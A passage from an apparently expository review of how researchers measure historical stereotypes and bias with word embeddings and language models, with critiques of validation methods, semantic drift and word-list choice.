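| **1930s** | 29% | −0.031 | 0.0058 |
| **1950s** | 21% | −0.049 | 0.0049 |
| **1970s** | 18% | −0.034 | 0.0036 |
| **1990s** | 12% | −0.028 | 0.0031 |

In every decade, occupations with a larger share of women lay closer to women's words, and the relation was statistically significant. Even gender-balanced occupations lay closer to men's words. A single regression line for all nine decades explained 24 per cent of the variation, and a model with a separate intercept for each decade explained 30 per cent. Garg and colleagues consider these figures similar and conclude that a given embedding score corresponds to roughly the same share of women in any decade.

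The fitted lines do not support that conclusion well. A score of −0.035 corresponds to an occupation with 78 per cent women on the 1950s line, but 29 per cent on the 1990s line. Between those decades, the predicted score of a balanced occupation rose by 0.020, the same rise that the single line would predict for a 40-percentage-point increase in women's share. The scores rank occupations fairly reliably within a decade, but researchers cannot interpret a given score the same way across decades.

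This weakens the paper's main evidence that the vectors track social change. The average bias score of the occupations moved towards women's words from the 1950s to the 1990s, as the average share of women in them rose. But much of the movement in the scores would have occurred in occupations whose workforce had not changed. Stereotypes may have weakened for all occupations, or writers may have begun to mention women in more kinds of text. The averages also don't show whether scores moved furthest for the occupations that women entered fastest, which would be a stricter test.

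Sakai and colleagues made a similar comparison for Japan, using separate word vectors for each year. Across 18 occupations and all available census years, women's share of workers and the bias score correlated at 0.36, so one explains about 13 per cent of the variation in the other. Lasting differences between occupations could produce this correlation without any change over time. For instance, *geisha* had the highest average score over the century and *lawyer* the lowest. Each occupation had at most nine census data points, and none showed a significant correlation on its own.

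If a bias score measures stereotypes, it should not match the census perfectly, since people can hold exaggerated ideas about who does a job. Garg and colleagues tested this with existing ratings by online workers in the United States of how strongly people associate occupations with men or women. For 44 occupations, the ratings explained 66 per cent of the variation in the Google News scores, compared with 45 per cent for the census. When both were in the same regression, the census was no longer a significant predictor. Occupations that people rated as more feminine than their workforce also tended to have more feminine bias scores than their workforce would predict, with a correlation of 0.81.

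This is the paper's strongest evidence that the scores measure stereotypes, but it comes from one set of modern vectors. No one collected such ratings in 1910, and the historical vectors fit the census less well than the Google News vectors do.

Ethnic groups are harder to measure. Garg and colleagues represented each group by 20 common surnames and compared the Google News scores with the 2010 census. The scores modestly predicted the share of Hispanic workers in an occupation (28 per cent of the variation) and poorly predicted the share of Asian workers (7 per cent). The researchers could not study Black Americans with this method because their most common surnames are also common among White Americans.

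### Personality traits and surveys

Occupations are convenient for testing, but most stereotypes concern character. Psychologists asked people in 1977 and 1990 how strongly they associated adjectives such as *headstrong* and *fickle* with men or women. Garg and colleagues compared these ratings with the scores of 230 adjectives in vectors from the same decades. The relation was significant both times but explained less than 10 per cent of the variation. SVD vectors explained slightly more, 12 to 13 per cent. Historical scores for single adjectives are therefore very noisy, so only averages over many words deserve much weight.

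Only one of the paper's checks compares a change in scores directly with a change in opinion. In 1933, 1951 and 1969, psychologists asked Princeton University students which traits they considered typical of various nationalities, including the Chinese. Traits that students attributed to the Chinese more often in 1969 than in 1933 also tended to move closer to Chinese surnames in the vectors, and the survey changes explained 47 per cent of the variation in the vector changes (p = 0.014). But the comparison covers at most 12 traits, including *sly*, *quiet* and *superstitious*, and the students were not typical of Americans.

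Kozlowski and colleagues tested their axes against people's judgments of a wider range of things. In 2016 and 2017, they asked 398 people in the United States to rate 59 items, including foods, sports, vehicles and first names, on scales for class, race and gender. For example, people rated how working class or upper class a steak is. For the past, they used a 1950s study in which 30 college students rated common words on 20 scales, such as *hard* to *soft*. Of those words, 349 had vectors.

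Kozlowski and colleagues conclude from these comparisons that a word's position on an axis reflects associations that many people share. The 1950s ratings are especially useful because they let researchers compare old text with the opinions of people alive at the time. But each survey covers a single period, and a method that places words correctly in the 1950s can still produce false movements between the 1910s and the 1950s, for the reasons that control corpora reveal.

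### Dating a change in attitudes

Garg and colleagues also looked for when attitudes changed. They scored a long list of adjectives by how close they were to words for women or men in each decade, then correlated the scores for each pair of decades. The correlations fell into two blocks, one for the decades up to the 1960s and one for the 1970s onwards. The break between these blocks was the largest and was statistically significant (p < 0.0001). The researchers link it to the women's movement, which was at its height then.

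The date of the break depends on the type of vectors and the words tested, however. With SVD vectors, the largest break came a decade later, between the 1970s and the 1980s, and six of the eight transitions between decades were significant. When the same test was applied to occupations instead of adjectives, the largest break with SGNS vectors came between the 1980s and the 1990s. The p-values are also probably too small, since the test treats the correlations as independent although many of them involve the same decades. The results indicate that descriptions of women changed in the later twentieth century, but they do not date the change precisely enough to identify a cause.

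Words for competence, such as *intelligent* and *logical*, moved towards women's words by 0.005 per decade between the 1960s and the 1990s. Garg and colleagues projected that women and men would be equally close to these words shortly after 2020. But the predicted score of a balanced occupation rose at the same rate over those decades, so the trend may mostly reflect a general movement towards women's words. Words for appearance, such as *attractive* and *ugly*, had no significant trend, which counts against a uniform movement of the whole vocabulary.

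The adjectives nearest to Asian surnames changed more visibly. In the 1910s they included *barbaric*, *monstrous* and *hateful*, and in the 1990s *passive*, *inhibited* and *sensitive*. The pattern of scores changed sharply between the 1950s and the 1960s and again between the 1970s and the 1980s. Garg and colleagues link the first change to the immigration law of October 1965, which opened the United States to many more Asian immigrants. But most of the text from the 1960s is too early to reflect the law's effects. The associations of Hispanic surnames, which the researchers used as a comparison, changed more gradually.

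Garg and colleagues say they could not directly validate their results on adjectives and changing attitudes because historical data on stereotypes are scarce. The only outside check on the dates of the breaks and on the trends for competence and for Asian Americans is therefore their agreement with well-known history. That agreement is weak evidence, because a century of American history includes events that could plausibly explain a change in almost any decade.

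Timing is more informative when an event is sudden. Garg and colleagues trained vectors on 1.8 million *New York Times* articles from 1988 to 2005, in three-year windows, and compared words for Islam and Christianity with words such as *bomb*, *terror* and *attack*. The words for Islam were closer to the terrorism words than those for Christianity throughout. The difference grew after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and again after the attacks of September 2001. These events almost certainly changed the newspaper's language. But reporting on attacks by Islamist groups would produce the same result as growing hostility towards Muslims, so the two cannot be told apart from the score.

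Japan offers another sharp dividing line. The Allied occupation after 1945 brought women the vote, a constitutional guarantee of equality and new labour laws. Sakai and colleagues trained vectors on books and magazines for each year, and scored 85 words for the home, 551 for work and 35 for politics. They fitted separate trends before and after 1945:

| Words | Yearly change, 1900–1944 | Yearly change, 1946–1998 |
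|---|---|---|
| **Home** | −0.00008 (not significant) | +0.00005 (not significant) |
| **Work** | −0.00017 | +0.00016 |
| **Politics** | −0.00027 | +0.00023 |

Words for work and politics moved towards men's words before the war and towards women's words after it. Words for the home stayed closest to women's words throughout. The changes are small: multiplying each politics trend by the length of its period gives a fall of about 0.012 before the war and a rise of about 0.012 after it. The post-war change therefore only reversed the pre-war one, leaving aside any jump in 1945.

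The pre-war decline may have had little to do with attitudes towards women. Sakai and colleagues point out that nationalist and military publications expanded in the 1930s, and that the lists include words such as *imperial decree* and *nation*, which writers used mainly in connection with male authority. They also estimate that men wrote 92 per cent of the books in 1944. If the decline came from wartime publishing, some of the later rise could be a return to normal. The researchers say their data cannot separate the effects of the reforms from those of women's growing employment or wider cultural change. The census comparison does not help here, because it covers 18 occupations and not the longer lists of words for home, work and politics.

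### New traits with a similar tone

Charlesworth and colleagues covered a longer period, using the vectors for all English Google Books from 1800 to 1999 to study 14 groups: White, Black, Asian, Irish, Hispanic and Native American people, men and women, and old, young, fat, thin, rich and poor people. For each group and decade, they ranked a list of traits by how much closer each was to that group than to a comparison group, rather than choosing the relevant traits in advance.

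Each group's leading traits changed quickly. On average, only 34 per cent of a group's top ten traits were still in its top ten a decade later, and 48 per cent of its top 50 were still in its top 50. The leading traits for women included *charming*, *lonely* and *helpless* in 1800, and *feminine*, *artificial* and *abusive* in 1990. *Abusive* probably reflects writing about the abuse of women rather than a belief that women are abusive. Some associations lasted much longer, and *helpless* was the leading trait for poor people in every decade.

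Lists of the top ten traits exaggerate how much stereotypes change. If 400 traits had normally distributed scores that correlated at 0.7 between neighbouring decades, only about a third of the top ten would recur from one decade to the next, even though scores across all 400 traits had changed only moderately. Charlesworth and colleagues observed a similar rate of recurrence. Some of the turnover must come from noise in the vectors, and measuring how much would require a shuffled control corpus.

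The researchers therefore also compared each group's similarity to the whole list of traits. The correlation between 1800 and 1990 averaged 0.52, ranging from 0.26 for Native Americans to 0.73 for women. They concluded that a group's image keeps much of its content over two centuries, and that racial and national stereotypes changed more than those about gender, age, weight and class.

Within a single decade, however, the traits' similarities to two contrasting groups, such as rich and poor people, correlated at 0.65 on average in the same paper. That is higher than the 0.52 correlation between the same group's similarities in 1800 and 1990. Many traits are close to or far from words for people in general, and this shared pattern contributes to the correlation over time. The relative scores used for the top-ten lists remove most of it, so correlating those scores between 1800 and 1990 would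 be a better test of whether stereotypes lasted.

Using present-day ratings of how positive each trait is, Charlesworth and colleagues found no significant trend in the average positivity of the top traits for nine of the 14 groups. The top traits became less positive for fat, Native American, Asian and young people, and less negative only for poor people. The content could change while the tone stayed negative, as when *untidy* replaced traits such as *lonely* for Black people. However, the lack of a significant trend does not prove that a group's image was stable, because each average comes from only ten traits and can vary a good deal from decade to decade.

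Survey results differ from the embeddings for some of the same groups. In 1933, 75 per cent of the Princeton students described Black Americans as lazy and 84 per cent as superstitious. In a repeat of the survey between 2000 and 2007, the figures were 11 and 3 per cent. Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that students had become unwilling to express negative stereotypes that were still evident in books. That may be true, but books also lag behind opinion, and they include reprints and descriptions of how people thought in the past. So although the surveys provide an outside check on the embeddings here, we can't tell from either source which is closer to what people believed.

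Kozlowski and colleagues also found both change and stability in ideas about social class. They used twentieth-century books to build axes for affluence, education, employment, status and cultivated taste, along with morality and gender. The angle between two axes shows how closely the ideas are related, with a right angle meaning no relation. The words that marked high or low class changed steadily from decade to decade, but the relations between the axes changed little. The main exception was education, which became closely linked to affluence independently of its link to cultivated taste. This fits the growing importance of qualifications in the labour market. However, the surveys tested only where words lie on an axis, so the findings about relations between axes have not been checked against outside evidence.

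In *Mechanisms upholding the persistence of stigma across 100 years of historical text*, Charlesworth and Hatzenbuehler (2024) extended the study of tone to 58 stigmatised groups, including homeless people, immigrants, smokers and people with various illnesses. For each decade from 1900 to 2000, they found the ten traits closest to each group. They scored each trait by its similarity to 25 positive and 25 negative words in the same decade, which avoids relying on modern ratings. The average score across all groups fell by 0.003 per decade (95 per cent credible interval 0.0017 to 0.0042). They regard this as practically no change and conclude that society maintains a steady level of negative stereotypes.

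Their definition of "practically no change" is generous, covering any slope smaller than a tenth of the standard deviation of the scores. If the slope is per decade, as its size suggests, a group could move by almost a full standard deviation over the century and still count as stable. The average fall adds up to 0.03, which is small but not obviously negligible, since homeless people, the 18th most negative group in 1900, had a score of only −0.10 that year.

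Charlesworth and Hatzenbuehler offer two explanations for the overall stability. For the 33 groups where the tone did not change significantly, they suggest that society repeatedly finds new negative traits for the same people. For the other 25, they suggest that hostility mostly moves from one group to another, so that the changes cancel out. Their own estimates contradict the second explanation, because the tone became more negative for all 25 groups, which leaves no group from which the hostility could have moved.

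The results were similar in COHA and with shorter lists of group words. Controlling for changes in the meaning of the group words did not alter the conclusion for the groups with suitable data. Some individual trends still cannot reflect attitudes. The steepest fall was for people with HIV, which nobody had identified before the 1980s. The group's leading traits in 1900 included *spiritual*, *ethical* and *artistic*, which must come from other uses of the group words.

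## How changing word meanings distort bias scores

A bias score can change between two decades for three reasons. Writers may have begun to portray the group differently, which is the change researchers want to measure. The group words may have changed meaning, as the labels for people with HIV must have done since 1900. Or the attribute words may have changed meaning. *Terrific*, for instance, once had a highly negative connotation, as Hamilton, Clark and colleagues (2016) point out in *Inducing Domain-Specific Sentiment Lexicons from Unlabeled Corpora*. If a list of positive words includes *terrific*, a group that writers of the 1850s found terrifying can appear to have been viewed favorably.

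The score alone cannot show which of these happened, because it depends on the angle between two vectors, and moving either one can produce the same angle.

### Two senses in one vector

The vector of a word with two senses is roughly a weighted average of one vector for each sense. Suppose the first sense accounts for a share p of the word's occurrences and has a bias score of a, while the second has a score of b. The word's own score is then about

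S = p·a + (1 − p)·b

Let the first sense have a score of 0.4 with some group and the second a score of −0.2. If the first sense falls from 80 to 30 per cent of occurrences, the word's score changes sign:

| | Share of first sense | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Earlier period** | 80% | 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × (−0.2) | 0.28 |
| **Later period** | 30% | 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × (−0.2) | −0.02 |

Nobody's attitude to the group changed in this example. Writers simply used the word more often in its second sense.

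In general, the change in the score between periods 1 and 2 has three parts:

S₂ − S₁ = (p₂ − p₁)(a₁ − b₁) + p₂(a₂ − a₁) + (1 − p₂)(b₂ − b₁)

The first part comes from the changing mixture of senses. Here it is −0.5 × 0.6, or −0.30, which is the whole change. The other two parts, which come from changes in how closely writers linked each sense to the group, are zero here. The parts can cancel out. If both senses had moved 0.30 closer to the group while the mixture shifted, the score would have stayed at 0.28 despite the real change in how writers used each sense.

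The formula is approximate because cosine similarity divides by a vector's length, and a mixture of two different vectors is shorter than either. If the two senses were at right angles, the scores would be 0.34 and −0.03. A researcher who knew the shares could subtract the first part, but a word embedding does not supply them.

### *Fat*, *thin* and *black*

In their study of 14 groups, Charlesworth and colleagues found that, over the two centuries as a whole, the traits associated with fat people were more positive than those for any other group. In 1850 the traits included *jolly*, *merry*, *honest* and *brave*. They explain that fatness suggested prosperity and good humour in the early decades. By 1950 the traits included *immoral* and *negligent*, and by 1990 *antisocial* and *inept*.

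Attitudes to fat people probably did become more negative, but other things affected the lists too. *Patient* appears in both 1950 and 1990, and Charlesworth and colleagues suspect that it comes from medical writing about patients with obesity. If so, it is not a compliment, as it would be if it described personality. The leading traits for thin people, the comparison group, in 1900 included both *flexible* and *rigid*, which sound more like descriptions of materials. Because the study ranks traits by how much closer they are to one group than to the other, a change in what writers called *thin* would also alter the results for fat people.

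*Black* has a single vector for both the colour and the racial group. American writers widely adopted it as the name for the group only in the late 1960s, so the share of its uses that refer to people probably rose. That change alone would move the vector away from words that often appear with the colour, such as words for clothing or the night.

Charlesworth and colleagues checked whether ambiguous labels or slurs affected their results, and report that adding or removing one term had little effect. This kind of check shows whether a single word is responsible for a result, but not whether several words changed together. If one of ten labels moves by 0.30 and the rest don't change, the average moves by 0.03, and dropping that label removes the change. If all ten labels move by 0.03, the average also moves by 0.03, and it still does after any one label is dropped.

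They also chose groups whose names had kept fairly stable dictionary meanings, and found that changes in a trait word's own meaning did not fully explain its changing association with a group. Those changes could still explain part of it.

### Old text and present-day ratings

Charlesworth and colleagues used ratings from present-day people to judge whether a group's traits were flattering, even for text from 1800. They recognise the problem, but point out that nobody can ask readers from 1800. They defend the choice by citing research on the Princeton surveys, in which favourability ratings of the traits correlated at about 0.88 over some 70 years.

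The correlation of 0.88 is over 70 years, which is much less than 200. If agreement kept declining at the same proportional rate, the correlation after 180 years would be about 0.72 (0.88^(180/70)).

*Modeling Word Emotion in Historical Language* (Hellrich, Buechel and Hahn, 2018) reports a similar figure from an experiment. Two doctoral students with experience of nineteenth-century texts rated 100 common English words as a person living in the 1830s would have. One of the nine-point scales ran from unpleasant to pleasant. For the 97 words that also had modern ratings, the correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66.

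Two raters make a noisy average, so the true agreement could be higher. It could also be lower, because the raters were modern people who may have carried some of their own feelings into the 1830s. Their explanations for the largest differences are more informative than the correlation itself:

| | 1830s rating | Modern rating | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***daughter*** | 3.5 | 6.7 | The influence of feminism |
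| ***strange*** | 2.0 | 4.7 | Obsolete senses to do with foreignness |

The word *strange* matters for research on immigrants. If the raters are right, the modern rating understates the hostility of an author who called newcomers strange in the 1830s.

Averaging over several traits partly cancels out errors of this sort. With a correlation of 0.66 between modern and historical ratings, a modern rating predicts a historical one with a typical error of 0.75 standard deviations. If the errors were independent, the average of ten traits would have an error of only 0.24 standard deviations. But ratings can also shift together. If all words related to foreignness or femininity became more positive, averaging would not help, and the groups most affected would be those that researchers study most.

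### Professions that appear, vanish or share a spelling

Lists of professions present different problems. In *Roadblocks in Gender Bias Measurement for Diachronic Corpora*, Alshahrani, Wali and colleagues (2022) considered how a standard test of gender bias would work on old Arabic and Chinese text. The test, which Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues designed in 2016 for modern English, builds a gender axis from ten word pairs, such as *she* and *he*, then measures how close 327 profession words lie to either end.

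Alshahrani and colleagues studied Arabic using a library of about 6,500 books, many of them religious, and a collection of poems from before the year 610 to the present. They chose 50 modern professions and 50 historical ones. The masculine word for an engineer occurs 17 times in the modern poems and never in the earlier ones, and the word for an electrician occurs four times. A list of modern professions therefore gives researchers almost nothing to measure in early text, and these words occur too rarely in later text to produce reliable vectors.

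Words for historical professions become rarer in the same way. The word for a slaver occurs 118 times in the books from before 1900 and 12 times in the later ones, but the older books contain about four times as much text, so its frequency per million words fell by a little more than half. An average over a fixed list of professions would thus depend on different professions in different periods.

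The feminine words for professions cause the most trouble. Arabic usually has a masculine and a feminine form for each profession, and some feminine forms also name a thing. The word for a female teacher can also mean a school, and the word for a female pilot can mean an airplane. Arabic has optional marks that help readers tell such words apart, but researchers usually delete them before training. The marks vary with a word's grammatical role, so keeping them would split one word into many rarer variants.

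An extension of the test to other languages averages the scores of each profession's forms, weighted by how often each form occurs. Suppose the masculine form of *pilot* occurs 200 times and scores −0.2, towards men, while the feminine form occurs 1,800 times, almost always meaning "airplane", and scores 0.1, towards women. The combined score is 0.07, so pilots appear slightly associated with women. The error would grow over the twentieth century as people wrote more about airplanes.

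In Chinese, Alshahrani and colleagues found changes even in the use of the simple gender pairs that define the axis. These changes are more serious than a change in the use of one profession's word, because every profession's score depends on the axis. They also cite evidence that individual Chinese characters carry less of a word's meaning than they once did, as writers have moved from single characters to longer words. A one-character word that works well as a group word in old text may therefore work poorly in modern text.

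### Names as group words

Researchers often use personal names as group words, partly because names have no dictionary meaning that could change. But a name may signal group membership only in some periods. Borenstein, Stańczak and colleagues (2023) faced this problem in *Measuring Intersectional Biases in Historical Documents*, which studies Caribbean newspapers from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Researchers usually measure racial bias by comparing typical names of white and non-white people. However, the newspapers rarely named non-white people, and the names popular among them differed greatly from modern ones. Borenstein and colleagues knew of no list of the historical names.

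The researchers instead compared the names of African or Caribbean countries with those of European countries. They found that the Caribbean countries were strongly linked with manual labour in the earlier decades, which they attribute to white migrants who came to work there. A score meant to describe non-white people therefore partly described white labourers.

Changes in usage can affect pronouns too. In another part of the study, software identified people in the newspapers and sorted them by gender and race. One of the researchers checked 56 cases and found that about 80 per cent were correct. Many of those wrongly classed as female seemed to be ships, which writers traditionally called *she*. As that custom fades, the associations of *she* will change for reasons unrelated to women.

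Kocyigit, Andy and Wijaya (2023), in *A Novel Method for Analysing Racial Bias*, used the full names of individuals instead of group labels. They collected the names of about 22,000 people connected with the United States from Wikidata, an online database, searched for them in Google's five-word sequences from 1850 to 2000, and found about 3,000. This gave them up to a hundred times as much text as the phrases *Black American* and *African American*, which hardly occur in the early decades.

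A full name usually refers to the same person in every decade, which makes it far more stable than a label like *Black*. But the set of people whom books mention changes over time. The name lists used by Kocyigit and colleagues include politicians, athletes, musicians and social leaders. If books of the 1870s mostly mentioned African American politicians and books of the 1970s mostly mentioned athletes, the words around the names would change even if writers' attitudes stayed the same. Kocyigit and colleagues found that the context around African American names changed most sharply between the 1900s and the 1910s. They connect this to political events, but a change in who was famous could have contributed.

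### How much the choice of words matters

The choice of words on a list can affect a bias score even within one period. Antoniak and Mimno (*Bad Seeds*, 2021) collected 178 word lists from 18 influential papers on bias. They then took six published lists of words for women and measured how close each was to a set of unpleasant words in two collections of book reviews. The six lists gave similar results in reviews of romances, but the results varied widely in reviews of history and biography. A researcher's conclusion about which genre portrayed women more negatively would therefore depend on the list.

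Some word lists contain the stereotype they are supposed to detect. A published list for ugliness includes *fat*, *chubby* and *wrinkled*. If a researcher used it to test whether writers considered fat people ugly, *fat* would have a cosine of 1 with itself, which would add 0.1 to an average over ten words. A widely used list of unpleasant words includes *divorce*, *jail*, *poverty* and *cancer*, which writers may mention more often in connection with some groups for reasons unrelated to dislike.

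Seven of the 18 papers reused word lists from earlier research on bias. Antoniak and Mimno recommend that researchers trace where a list came from, compare it with alternatives and publish every word. These steps matter even more in historical research, because most lists come from modern psychology, censuses or websites. *Divorce*, for example, may have suited an experiment in the 1990s, but it surely had different associations in the 1850s.

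The choice of formula also affects the results. *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (Bommasani and Liang, 2022) applied several bias scores to word vectors from each decade of the twentieth century and compared the average score of 104 professions with US labour statistics. For gender, the rank correlations ranged from −0.65 to 0.83. The relative norm difference reached only 0.13, whereas a cosine version of the same score reached 0.76. Each correlation rests on only about ten decades, so a score could correlate strongly just by rising steadily as more women took paid work.

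Their own score had the highest correlation, and it has a property that helps with one type of drift. Let x and y be an attribute word's similarities to two groups. If equal similarities count as no bias, the score is

(x − y) / (x + y)

Suppose a word has similarities of 0.4 and 0.2 to two groups, and then gains a new sense unrelated to either, which halves both similarities. The simple difference falls from 0.2 to 0.1, as if the bias had weakened, while the difference divided by the sum stays at 0.33. This ratio does not correct for a new sense that is itself linked to one of the groups. It is also unreliable when similarities are near zero. In the data of Charlesworth and colleagues, for example, *able* has a similarity of 0.04 to men and −0.02 to women, which gives a score of 3 when the maximum should be 1.

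### A sentiment lexicon for each period

Researchers can estimate how positive each word was when a text was written, instead of applying modern ratings to old text. SocialSent, the software that Hamilton and colleagues released with their 2016 paper on sentiment, does this in four steps.

1. **Train vectors on one period.** For historical English, they used each decade of COHA and SVD vectors.

2. **Build a network.** The program links each word to its nearest neighbours, with stronger links between more similar words.

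3. **Spread the sentiment.** It starts from ten positive words, such as *good* and *happy*, and ten negative words, such as *bad* and *evil*. Scores pass from these seed words along the links, so a word surrounded by positive words becomes positive too.

4. **Check the seeds.** It repeats the calculation 50 times with seven randomly chosen words from each list. If a word's score varies a lot, it depends too much on particular seeds.

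The calculation in step 3 repeats one update until the scores settle:

p(new) = β·T·p(old) + (1 − β)·s

Here p holds the score of every word, T spreads scores along the links, and s holds the starting scores of the seeds. A larger β gives more weight to a word's neighbours and less to the seeds. The program runs the update once for the positive seeds and once for the negative ones, and a word's final score is its positive result divided by the sum of its positive and negative results.

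Hamilton and colleagues found that over 5 per cent of the words with a clear sentiment switched from positive to negative, or the reverse, between 1850–1880 and 1970–2000. More than 25 per cent of all words changed sentiment label, including moves to or from neutral. *Lean* went from suggesting weakness to suggesting muscle, and *pathetic* went from something like "passionate" to "inadequate".

The 25 per cent figure is hard to interpret because the method's labels are unreliable. When the researchers tested its three-way labels on COHA text from the 2000s against an established modern lexicon, the F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, was 53 out of 100. Giving every word the most common label scored 24. With this much error, many words would change label between periods even if their sentiment had stayed the same. Averaging over several decades reduces the error, but measuring how much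 remains would require a shuffled control corpus. The 5 per cent figure is less vulnerable because it takes a larger error to move a word from positive to negative.

The method works only if the seed words keep their sentiment over time, so the researchers checked them in the *Oxford English Dictionary*. One of the ten negative seeds is *poor*, so a study of how writers portrayed poor people could not use this lexicon without partly assuming that the portrayal was negative.

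A short list of stable seeds may also not be the best choice. Hellrich and colleagues compared 19 of these 20 seeds with about 1,000 words that had modern ratings, without removing any that might have changed. They used each list to predict their 1830s ratings, with three methods and two kinds of vectors. The longer list did better in all six combinations, with a best correlation of 0.37 against 0.31 for the short list. They conclude that restricting the seeds to supposedly stable words makes predictions worse.

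The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. Only one of the six differences was statistically significant, and all six come from the same 100 words, so they are not independent confirmations. The correlations also average over ratings of excitement and control, whereas Hamilton and colleagues chose their seed words only for being positive or negative. The longer list also did better on text from the 2000s (0.56 to 0.33), where no rating was out of date, so its advantage seems to come from its length. A fairer test would compare two long lists, one without the words that had clearly changed meaning.

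### Removing insults that changed sides

Kocyigit and colleagues wanted to know how often insulting or otherwise "toxic" words occurred near the names of African Americans and White Americans. They started from a published modern list of 3,360 such words and, for each decade, removed those that had not been toxic at the time. To identify these words, they used axes of meaning, each running between two opposed groups of adjectives.

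They selected the ten axes, out of 732, on which the toxic words clustered most strongly around one end in the 1990s. The leading ones were regular–irregular, educated–ignorant, superior–inferior and normal–abnormal. They then rebuilt the axes for each decade and removed a word from that decade's list if it had switched sides on more than half of them. After this correction, toxic words were more common around African American names in every period, and still 50 per cent more common in the most recent decades.

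The filter removes *fascist* in the 1930s and 1940s, which the researchers link to the spread of nationalist ideas before the Second World War. It also removes *hooker* in several decades of the nineteenth century, perhaps because of Joseph Hooker, a general in the American Civil War. A modern list would have counted both words, although neither was an insult in most of the old text.

Other removals look accidental. For example, *criminal* is missing from the lists for the 1870s, 1970s and 1990s but not from those for the 1950s or 1980s. A word near the middle of all ten axes could switch sides because of small errors in its vector. If an independent coin toss decided whether it switched on each axis, it would switch on six or more 38 per cent of the time.

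Some of the words are also very common. *People* is absent from the lists for the 1890s, 1920s and 1990s, so it apparently counted as toxic in the 1980s but not in the 1990s. Adding or removing such a common word can change the measured rate of toxicity even if what authors wrote stays the same.

The filter only removes words, as Kocyigit and colleagues acknowledge, so it cannot add insults from 1850 that readers no longer recognise. Early text will therefore tend to look less toxic than it was, which could exaggerate the increase they report for the first half of the twentieth century. Comparing the two groups within a decade is more reliable because the same list applies to both, although a forgotten insult aimed mainly at one group would still affect the result.

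### Screening a list with the global and local measures

A more general way to check a word list is to compute the global and local measures of change for every word on it, between the first and last periods of the study. The same calculation on a shuffled control corpus shows how large each measure gets by chance for words of similar frequency. A word needs attention if its measured change exceeds, say, 95 per cent of those chance values.

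| Global change | Local change | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | **Low** | Stable use | Keep the word |
| **High** | **High** | A new sense | Read passages from both periods, and replace the word if the new sense is irrelevant |
| **High** | **Low** | The word moved together with its neighbours | Check whether the whole topic moved |
| **Low** | **High** | Some neighbours changed meaning | Check the neighbours |

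This would probably flag *gay* on a list of cheerful words, because the word's neighbours have changed. But the measures can only show which words to examine, and dropping every flagged word automatically would be a mistake.

A word can be flagged as unstable because of the social change the researcher wants to measure. Suppose the scores of five occupations moved towards women by 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.10 and 0.14, an average of 0.06. The vectors of the last two may have moved because many women entered those occupations and writers began to use the words about women. If the researcher drops both words as unstable, the average falls to 0.02 and leaves out most of the social change.

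One way to reduce this problem is to ignore movement along the gender axis when looking for drift. If g is the axis, scaled to length 1, and w is an occupation's vector, the researcher can calculate both measures from

w′ = w − (w · g) g

which removes the part of the vector that lies along the axis. An occupation would then not be flagged just for moving towards women's words. This is only a partial solution, because an occupation that opens to women may acquire other new associations at the same time, for example with education or family life.

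### Error or signal

No screening method can completely separate drift in word meaning from social change, because a word's meaning in an embedding consists of its associations. If a researcher removed all changes in meaning, each word would keep the same associations in every period, and every group's reputation would appear constant.

One view is that changed meaning is an error to correct. If a polling company changed the wording of a question between two surveys, it could not treat the difference in answers as a change in opinion. Similarly, a researcher who scores a group against *terrific* in 1850 and 1990 is measuring two different things, because the word's meaning changed. Kocyigit and colleagues take this approach when they filter their list of toxic words.

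The opposite view is that changes in meaning are often the best evidence of changed attitudes. The word *daughter* meant a female child in the 1830s and still does. If the historical ratings are right, people's feelings about having or being a daughter changed, and a filter for unstable words could remove *daughter* because of that change. Charlesworth and colleagues also expect attitudes and labels to influence each other. Changing attitudes to a group can push some labels out of use or give them new meanings, and different labels for a group, such as *Black* and *African American*, bring different images to mind.

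When a word's meaning changes, the resulting change in a bias score may be an error or may reflect a real change in attitudes. Attribute words are the scale against which group words are measured, so a change in their meaning usually causes an error, unless they changed because of their association with the group. A change in a group word can also cause an error if the word began to refer to something else, as *gay* did. If the word still refers to the same group, as *daughter* does, its new associations may reflect changed attitudes. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases using word vectors, but they often can by checking dictionaries and a sample of the original passages.

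Even then, whether to remove a word can depend on the research question. In the 1930s, *fascist* was the name of Italy's governing party as well as a term of abuse. A researcher counting insults in books from 1935 has good reason to remove it, but removing it from a study of how attitudes to fascism changed would remove the change the study is trying to measure.

Bommasani and Liang argue that any bias score makes sense only relative to a stated reference, such as equal association with every group or the actual make-up of the workforce. Researchers studying historical text also need to state whether they are using the meanings words had for readers at the time or the meanings they have now. They can also publish their scores with and without the words whose meanings changed most. If a trend appears only when those words are included, other people can read the passages that contain them and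 judge whether attitudes or meanings changed.

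## Using language models to study meaning in historical text

A word embedding has only one vector for *Black*, whether the word describes a colour or a group of people. Language models, which learn to predict words from the surrounding text, can keep the two uses apart because they calculate a separate vector for every occurrence of a word. Researchers call these vectors contextual embeddings.

*Large Language Models for History, Philosophy, and Sociology of Science* (Simons, Zichert and Wüthrich, 2025) explains how the vectors form. The model splits a sentence into words and parts of words and gives each piece a starting vector. Each layer then updates every vector using the others in the sentence, so *cell* has a different vector near *prisoner* than near *battery*. BERT, which many historical studies use, was trained to predict hidden words from the text on both sides. Generative models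 such as GPT use only the text that comes before.

### Comparing two sets of occurrences

To measure semantic change, researchers collect sentences from two periods that contain the same word, run them all through the same model, and keep the word's vector from each sentence. This gives one set of vectors for each period. The sets need no alignment because one model produced both.

There are two common ways to compare the sets. If every vector has length 1, and m(A) and m(B) are the average vectors of the two sets, the scores are

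distance between averages = 1 − cos( m(A), m(B) )

average pairwise distance = 1 − m(A) · m(B)

The second formula gives the same result as pairing every earlier use with every later use and averaging the cosine distances. The two scores can disagree, as these invented examples in two dimensions show:

| | Earlier uses | Later uses | Distance between averages | Average pairwise distance | Corrected pairwise distance |
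|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two senses, no change** | half at 0°, half at 90° | the same | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **A second sense appears** | all at 0° | half at 0°, half at 90° | 0.29 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| **Uses spread out** | all at 0° | half at 60°, half at −60° | 0 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| **A new sense replaces the old** | all at 0° | all at 90° | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average pairwise distance is 0.5 for a word with two stable senses, because many of the pairs mix the senses. The distance between averages misses the word whose uses spread out evenly in both directions. The last column subtracts the average distance between uses within each period:

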